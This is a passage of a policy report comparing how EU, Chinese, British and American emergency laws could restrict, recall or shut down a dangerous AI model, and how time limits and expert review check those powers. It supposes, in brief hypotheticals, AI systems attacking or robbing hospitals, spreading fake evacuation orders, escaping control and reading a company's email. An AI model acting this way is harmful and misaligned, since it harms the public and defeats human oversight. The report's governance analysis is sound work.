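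3. It can ask the developer to comply with its duties or, if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall can include disabling a model that customers already use.

The Act calls the last two steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The American bill's maximum penalty of $20 million a day would reach a similar amount in about a month.

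The Act requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". It does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate the model first, and it sets no expiry date for these measures. But EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and the developer has fairly good rights of defence. The Commission must state its exact reasons and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, to suspend it while they consider the case, or to reduce a fine.

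Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June, apart from access to a court. But they are designed for a regulator that has weeks to act. If a model were attacking hospitals and had to be stopped immediately, the Commission could do little more than send its developer an urgent request, since the Act does not let Commission staff enter a data centre and switch off machines. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the French or German authorities would have to shut down the machines themselves under their own laws. The Commission also has no power over a model outside the European market, so a model recalled in Europe might keep running in the United States.

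The Commission may at least hear of an incident quickly. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days.

A second European law, the Digital Services Act, gives the Commission powers to use in a crisis, meaning an extraordinary event that seriously threatens public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the Commission can order online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services are making the threat worse, and to act if they are. The order can last three months and be extended once, by up to three more.

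This mechanism would be useful if an AI system were flooding social media with fake evacuation orders. The companies would choose their own measures, so the Commission could not dictate which posts to remove. That protects speech from direct government control, although a company facing a large fine may well remove more than it needs to. The mechanism would not let the Commission shut down a model, and would cover a chatbot only if the Commission had designated it as one of these very large services.

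### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, divides the handling of emergencies into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Officials issue warnings in four colours, from blue up to red, and higher levels of government take charge of more serious incidents.

China added AI to this system in its national emergency plan of February 2025. That April, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to build systems to warn of AI risks and respond to them. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that China had yet to work out concrete methods for the prevention and warning phases. It suggested that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance which safety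 measures each level of danger would require.

The response phase is more developed because it relies on powers that officials already use in other emergencies. Governments from county level upwards can requisition equipment and buildings. During what Chinese law calls a social security incident, such as a riot or a terrorist attack, they can also control the supply of electricity, gas and water to a particular area. An American official has no comparable power to cut off a single data centre. It is unclear whether a malfunctioning AI system would count as such an incident, but local officials would probably act before that legal question was settled.

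China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in specific regions to protect national security and public order and deal with a major social security incident. The State Council, the country's cabinet, must decide on or approve the restriction. The law calls these measures temporary but sets no maximum length. The government blocked most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, long before the law existed.

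Chinese law limits emergency powers. Emergency measures must match the danger, and officials must choose the option that best protects people's rights. They must end the measures once the danger is under control. They must also return requisitioned property and pay fair compensation for its use or loss. Governments must file their emergency decisions with the standing committee of the legislature at the same level and report to it afterwards.

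Outside review is much weaker in China. A company can sue an official body over a particular measure, such as taking its servers, and might be compensated. But courts do not accept suits against "acts of state" in areas such as national defence, or against orders that apply to the public in general. A regional network cut-off would probably count as such a general order, so residents would have almost no way to challenge it. Judges also work under the Communist Party's leadership, and Chinese journalists can't freely investigate whether an emergency was real.

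### How the powers compare

| | Britain: Civil Contingencies Act | EU: AI Act | China: emergency and cybersecurity laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat of serious damage, an urgent need, and existing law that may not be enough | The Commission considers the step "necessary and appropriate" | An emergency that causes or may cause serious harm; for network restrictions, a major social security incident |
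| Decision-maker | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone | The European Commission | County government or higher; the State Council for network restrictions |
| Time limit | 30 days, renewable; Parliament must approve within 7 | None | None fixed, but measures must end once the danger is under control |
| Review by a court | Yes, and judges can strike the regulations down | Yes, in the EU's courts | For some individual measures, but not for general orders |
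| Compensation | Optional under the Act, though human rights law usually requires it | Only if the Commission broke the law seriously enough | Required for requisitioned property; no specific right after a network cut-off |

Britain's general law is one of the broadest, but it has the clearest limits of the three. Its main weakness in an AI incident is that nobody has prepared to use it. Ministers could fix this without passing new clause 12 by drafting template regulations for a data centre shutdown, publishing them for comment and practising with a few operators. EU officials, by contrast, can learn a great deal about a model before anything goes wrong, but they would depend on the developer or a national government to stop it.

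China's government could probably act fastest, because it has large AI developers within its borders and few people could delay it. That speed would help only if officials had identified the right system. If they blamed the wrong data centre or cut off the wrong province, hardly anyone outside the government could make them correct the mistake.

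## Do time limits and oversight keep emergency powers in check?

In 1976 the US Congress gave itself a simple way to stop a president who misused an emergency. The Supreme Court took it away seven years later, and presidents have since kept dozens of emergencies in force by renewing them every year. Some other countries and American states have stricter limits. These limits have worked best where officials needed legislators to vote to extend emergency powers, and the legislators knew what they were voting on.

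### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. It also found some 470 laws that gave presidents special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president may still declare one whenever he decides it exists. But he must publish the declaration, name the laws he intends to use and report his spending to Congress. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice renewing it.

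An emergency declaration gives the president powers that Congress has scattered through other laws. The Brennan Center counts 137 of them, plus 13 that become available only if Congress itself declares the emergency. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that they include closing or taking over communications facilities and freezing Americans' assets without a judge's approval. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) finds that nearly 100 provisions have no meaningful condition beyond the declaration. A president who declared an emergency over a rogue AI system could use any of these without first showing that the power was related to AI.

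Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress can make decisions of this kind only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. The Cato Institute records majorities against him of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate. Before 1983, those majorities would have been enough to end the emergency, but they fell far short of the 286 House votes and 60 Senate votes that opponents needed to override his vetoes.

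Congress may not even get to vote on ending an emergency. The Act lets any member force a vote, but Goitein notes that House leaders blocked every such attempt in 2025. That March, for example, the House decided that the remaining days of its session would not count as days for resolutions against Trump's tariff emergencies.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 2026. About 48 were still in force, which matches the count in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. In 2019 there were 34, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*. President Carter declared the oldest of those still in force 47 years ago, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, to freeze Iranian government property.

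Renewing a national emergency has become a formality. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 terrorist attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). That November, four renewals appeared in the Congressional Record on a day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds (Bureaucracy Times, *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook*, 2026). The Brennan Center notes that an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the government then renewed it as if it had never ended.

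Congress has ended an emergency itself only once, when it passed a resolution in early 2023 ending the Covid-19 emergency. President Biden signed it that April, but he had already planned to end the emergency in May.

The danger to Americans' liberties is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreigners. But an emergency over foreign misuse of AI would probably also be used for sanctions, and nothing in the Act would make it end.

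### Should legislatures and courts defer?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts should defer to the executive during an emergency. They accept that officials make mistakes in a crisis, but they think judges and legislators are at a greater disadvantage because they move slowly, lack secret information and rely on rules made for ordinary times. They also doubt that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with each crisis leaving the government stronger.

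The evidence is mixed on whether emergency powers outlast the emergency. Most temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule, and section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed after repeated renewals. France, however, made emergency powers permanent.

Posner and Vermeule's case for deference is weaker for AI than for terrorism. It assumes that the executive knows more than anyone who might challenge it. After a terrorist attack that is often true, but the company that built an AI model will usually know far more about it than the government does. If judges simply deferred, they would be ignoring the best-informed party in the room. (The company also has the most to lose, so they shouldn't simply believe it either.)

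Judges defer to the government unevenly in practice. Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal studied the US Supreme Court's civil liberties decisions from 1941 to 2001 in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005) and found that the Court protected rights less during wars, but only in cases unrelated to the war. Goitein describes similar unevenness among lower courts in 2025. Several judges thought they had to accept the president's account of the facts, while a Trump-appointed judge in Oregon blocked a deployment of troops to Portland because the facts did not support it.

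Diamond wants judges to take a "harder look" when a government has repeatedly declared doubtful emergencies. Judges could hold hearings on the evidence, let challengers demand documents, and ask whether the official reason was the real one. In a case like Anthropic's in June, a judge could ask why Commerce restricted Fable but not other models that found the same flaws.

### Breaking the law openly

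Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worries that when officials and judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, the stretched version will remain after the crisis ends. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who believe a disaster leaves them no lawful option should break the law, admit it publicly, and accept the consequences. The public might then forgive them, for example by re-electing them or through a law that protects them from lawsuits, or it might punish them. Since officials can't know which will happen, they should hesitate unless the danger is very great.

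Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre is robbing hospitals, and the energy secretary orders the utility to cut the centre's power. Under Gross's scheme, she would admit that the Federal Power Act doesn't allow this order. That would be more honest than claiming that the Act's phrase "other causes" covers AI, and it would leave no precedent for the next secretary.

But the secretary can't open the switch herself, so the scheme depends on the utility's managers breaking the law with her. They might reasonably refuse to risk their company in the hope of being forgiven.

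Gross's scheme also needs openness, which is hard to get when the evidence is secret. President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping stayed hidden for four years. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped him, although much of what they had done was still secret, so they were forgiven without the public accounting that Gross wants. In 2024 the Supreme Court also weakened the threat of punishment by giving former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. A president who broke the law to stop an AI system would therefore have less to fear than Gross assumed.

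### A vote that gets harder to win

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman of Yale Law School proposes requiring larger majorities to extend emergency powers as time passes. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority. The next two-month extension would need a 60% majority, the one after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

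Suppose the president orders a company to shut down a model on 1 March, the executive has two weeks, and both houses of Congress must approve each extension. With every member voting, the numbers would be:

| Period | Votes needed to continue (House, Senate) | Votes that can end the order in one house |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 March | None | None |
| 15 March–14 May | 218, 51 | 218 representatives or 50 senators |
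| 15 May–14 July | 261, 60 | 175 representatives or 41 senators |
| 15 July–14 September | 305, 70 | 131 representatives or 31 senators |
| From 15 September, every two months | 348, 80 | 88 representatives or 21 senators |

After about six and a half months, just over a fifth of either house could end the order. Today, ending a national emergency over a president's veto takes the votes of 290 representatives and 67 senators.

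The rising threshold gives the president a good reason to share evidence. A president who needs 80 senators has to convince many of his opponents, and he can't do that with a claim they can't check. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to the documents. Under his scheme, the June order against Anthropic would have needed a vote by 26 June, two weeks after it began, and Commerce would have had to show Congress more than it had shown the company.

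The scheme suits a flaw that engineers can fix in weeks better than a model that nobody can make safe. The danger from such a model would not lessen over six months, yet 21 senators could put it back on sale, and the company would know how few it needed to persuade. Ackerman could answer that six months is long enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law against the model, and that a permanent danger shouldn't be handled with emergency powers anyway. That answer is mostly convincing, provided Congress starts work on the law at once.

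South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes a simple majority the first time and 60% after that. In March 2020, the government avoided these rules by declaring a "state of disaster" over Covid-19 under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it every month without a vote, and it lasted just over two years. The strict limits on states of emergency did little because officials had a more convenient power available, as Commerce did when it used export law in June.

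### Do stronger emergency powers save lives?

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done the most extensive statistical work on emergency constitutions, the parts of constitutions that deal with emergencies. About nine in ten constitutions have such provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored the texts on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets.

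In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared scores for the emergency powers in countries' constitutions with deaths from natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, the opposite of what we would expect if emergency powers helped governments respond. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power and neglect the disaster itself. In separate work on terrorism, they found that states of emergency tended to make repression worse.

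This finding is a problem for Posner and Vermeule, but it doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths. Countries with weak institutions may both write generous emergency clauses and build houses that collapse in earthquakes. Earthquakes are also a poor model for a threat that spreads between computers, where a few hours' delay could matter much more. The results apply to the United States only indirectly, because its emergency powers come almost entirely from statutes.

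### Real reviews and routine renewals

Research on anti-terrorism laws gives little reason to expect that expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, will make legislators reconsider emergency powers once the panic is over. The political scientist John Finn examined such laws in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) and found little sign that the clauses had led to the careful review their supporters promised.

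Legislators tend to renew emergency powers because they will be blamed if they let one lapse and an attack follows, but not if they renew one that is useless. Usually only the government has detailed evidence about how well a power works, and legislators often have to accept or reject all the powers together. In Britain, control orders restricted terrorism suspects' movements without a trial. Parliament had to renew them every year from 2005, and did so each time until a new government replaced them in 2011.

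A deadline can be more effective when someone prepares for it, as happens in Texas. Since 1977, most of the state's agencies have had an expiry date, usually 12 years away. A commission's staff investigate each agency and publish their findings before the legislature votes. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies this way. Giving up a security power is much harder than abolishing a licensing board, but the same preparation could help with an AI order if an independent team had to report on it a few weeks before it expired.

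Canada's Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after an emergency ends. The government first used the Act in February 2022, to clear protesters' lorries from Ottawa and several border crossings, and the emergency lasted nine days. The judge who led the inquiry obtained cabinet records that outsiders rarely see. He concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024. Both decisions came too late to help anyone whose bank account the government had frozen, but any future cabinet that uses the Act will know it must face an inquiry.

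### How American states limited their governors

In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters gave their legislature the kind of power that Congress lost in *Chadha*. They amended the state constitution so that the legislature can end a governor's disaster declaration by a majority vote that the governor can't veto. Declarations also now expire after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The legislature ended the state's Covid-19 emergency within weeks of the amendment.

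In June 2023, part of a major motorway in Philadelphia collapsed. The governor declared an emergency and traffic was moving again 12 days later, so Pennsylvania's time limit on emergencies did not get in the way. But in August 2021, legislators let an emergency over opioid deaths lapse, although the governor wanted to extend it and people were still dying. Emergency powers are a bad way to deal with a problem that lasts for years, but something has to replace them when they end.

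Kentucky's legislature limited its governor's emergency orders to 30 days, and the state's Supreme Court allowed the limit to take effect in August 2021. Legislators then met for three days and considered the measures separately, extending the emergency itself but cancelling the rule requiring masks in schools. Other states went further. Kaiser Health News found in September 2021 that at least 26 states had permanently weakened public health powers, and some of the new laws restricted basic tools such as quarantine. Nobody has shown how these changes will affect death rates in the next epidemic.

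State legislatures might also have to keep government running after an AI disaster. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines provisions in 35 state constitutions that let legislatures take unusual steps to do this after a catastrophe. The provisions derive from a federal template written during the Cold War. Legislatures have hardly ever used them, so courts have not settled what triggers them or how far they go. Many refer to disasters caused by "enemy attack", which might cover a foreign government's use of AI against a state but would not obviously cover an American company losing control of its model. Washington State's voters avoided this problem in 2019 by adding "catastrophic incidents" to their provision. Frazier is right that other states should settle in advance whether their provisions cover AI disasters.

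Even a legislature with clear powers may not be in session. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every other year, and only the governor can call it back. A 30-day limit does little to check a governor who can decide whether the legislature meets to vote.

### The ARTICLE ONE Act

A bill before Congress would end national emergencies unless Congress approves them, reversing the current rule. Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced it on 20 August 2026. Roy says the pandemic showed the dangers of open-ended powers (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). The idea has had support from both parties for years. A Senate committee approved a version by 12 votes to 2 in 2019, and a House committee approved another in September 2024 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen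 Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would end an emergency declaration after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. Committees could not block the resolution, because it would leave them automatically after ten days. Congress could approve only some of the powers the president had named. Each yearly renewal would need another vote. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.

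This would be much better than the present law, and it avoids the problem in *Chadha* because Congress would not need to override a veto. But emergencies that use only IEEPA, the sanctions law, would stay under the old rules. Cohen objects that an emergency from the Carter administration is still in effect, but his bill would probably not end it, because Carter relied on IEEPA.

The exception would also cover freezing the accounts of foreign criminals running a stolen model. An order closing radio stations and mobile phone masts would need approval after 30 days. The June order against Anthropic would not need that approval, because export controls don't depend on a declared emergency. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would not need it either, but Congress could add the same 30-day rule to that bill.

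Under another clause, if an emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days begin only when it next convenes. That is sensible for a short disruption, but a severe cyberattack that grounded flights and cut communications could leave the president's powers without a deadline for weeks. Congress could add an outer limit of perhaps 60 days.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would end every emergency after five years. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) would limit the president's wartime powers over communications and make him show Congress his "presidential emergency action documents", the secret orders that officials draft in advance for a catastrophe. An order to shut down networks after an AI attack could already be among them, and hardly anyone outside the executive would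 know. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) and Joshua Braver see an opportunity for Congress to start limiting these powers now. They propose short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill.

### Who can check evidence that is secret and technical?

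A vote in Congress is a poor way to decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous. Most members can't judge the evidence, and many would not see it. They kept renewing section 215 without knowing how the government was using it. State legislators are in a worse position, since few have security clearances. A legislature is better suited to deciding whether a restriction is worth the burden on users, once someone it trusts has checked the facts.

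A judge with a technical expert is the best option for the first check. Britain already has a timetable that could work. When a minister issues an urgent surveillance warrant, a senior judge must review it within three working days, and the warrant lapses if the judge refuses to approve it. American judges can appoint their own experts, though they rarely do. A 2015 law also lets the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court call on outside advisers, including technical ones.

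Experts can often test technical evidence, unlike most secret intelligence. A judge can't easily find out whether an informant is telling the truth, but an expert could try a jailbreak on the restricted model, then on its competitors, and report whether it gave attackers anything new. This might take a few days. Testing would be harder after a loss of control, because a system that had escaped once might not do so again in a test. A neutral expert could also be difficult to find, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the company concerned or its rivals.

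The company should also see the evidence. In some terrorism cases, Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the suspect but normally can't discuss it with him afterwards. A developer rarely needs to be denied evidence in this way. Attackers must not learn how a jailbreak works, but the developer has to know to fix it. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence in June, and the need for secrecy from the public doesn't explain that. The government might have reason to withhold evidence if it suspected the company's own executives or feared that a rogue system was reading the company's email. Officials could then brief a few cleared employees in person, or use a special advocate if nobody at the company could be trusted.

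Much of the evidence may not need to be secret. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied only on the public record, although the government had also filed classified evidence.

Independent reviewers are better suited to orders that last for months. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He and a security-cleared team, which included a technical expert, studied about 60 secret cases. He concluded in his public report that the case was proven for three of the four powers, but not yet for bulk hacking. The review took about three months, so such a review could inform a decision to renew an AI shutdown order but not the decision to issue one.

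The United States has a comparable body in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which showed how little the bulk collection of phone records had achieved. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, too few to take formal action. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board had also lacked enough members for most of 2017 and 2018. Even with all its members, it reviews only counter-terrorism, so Congress would have to widen its remit to cover AI.

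Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, in the same month. A reviewer whom the president can remove is a weak check on the president's order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, is more independent of the president because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. It has also had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. The office couldn't cancel an order, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. But it could examine the secret test results, tell Congress whether they support the order, and publish the parts of its reasoning that attackers couldn't use.
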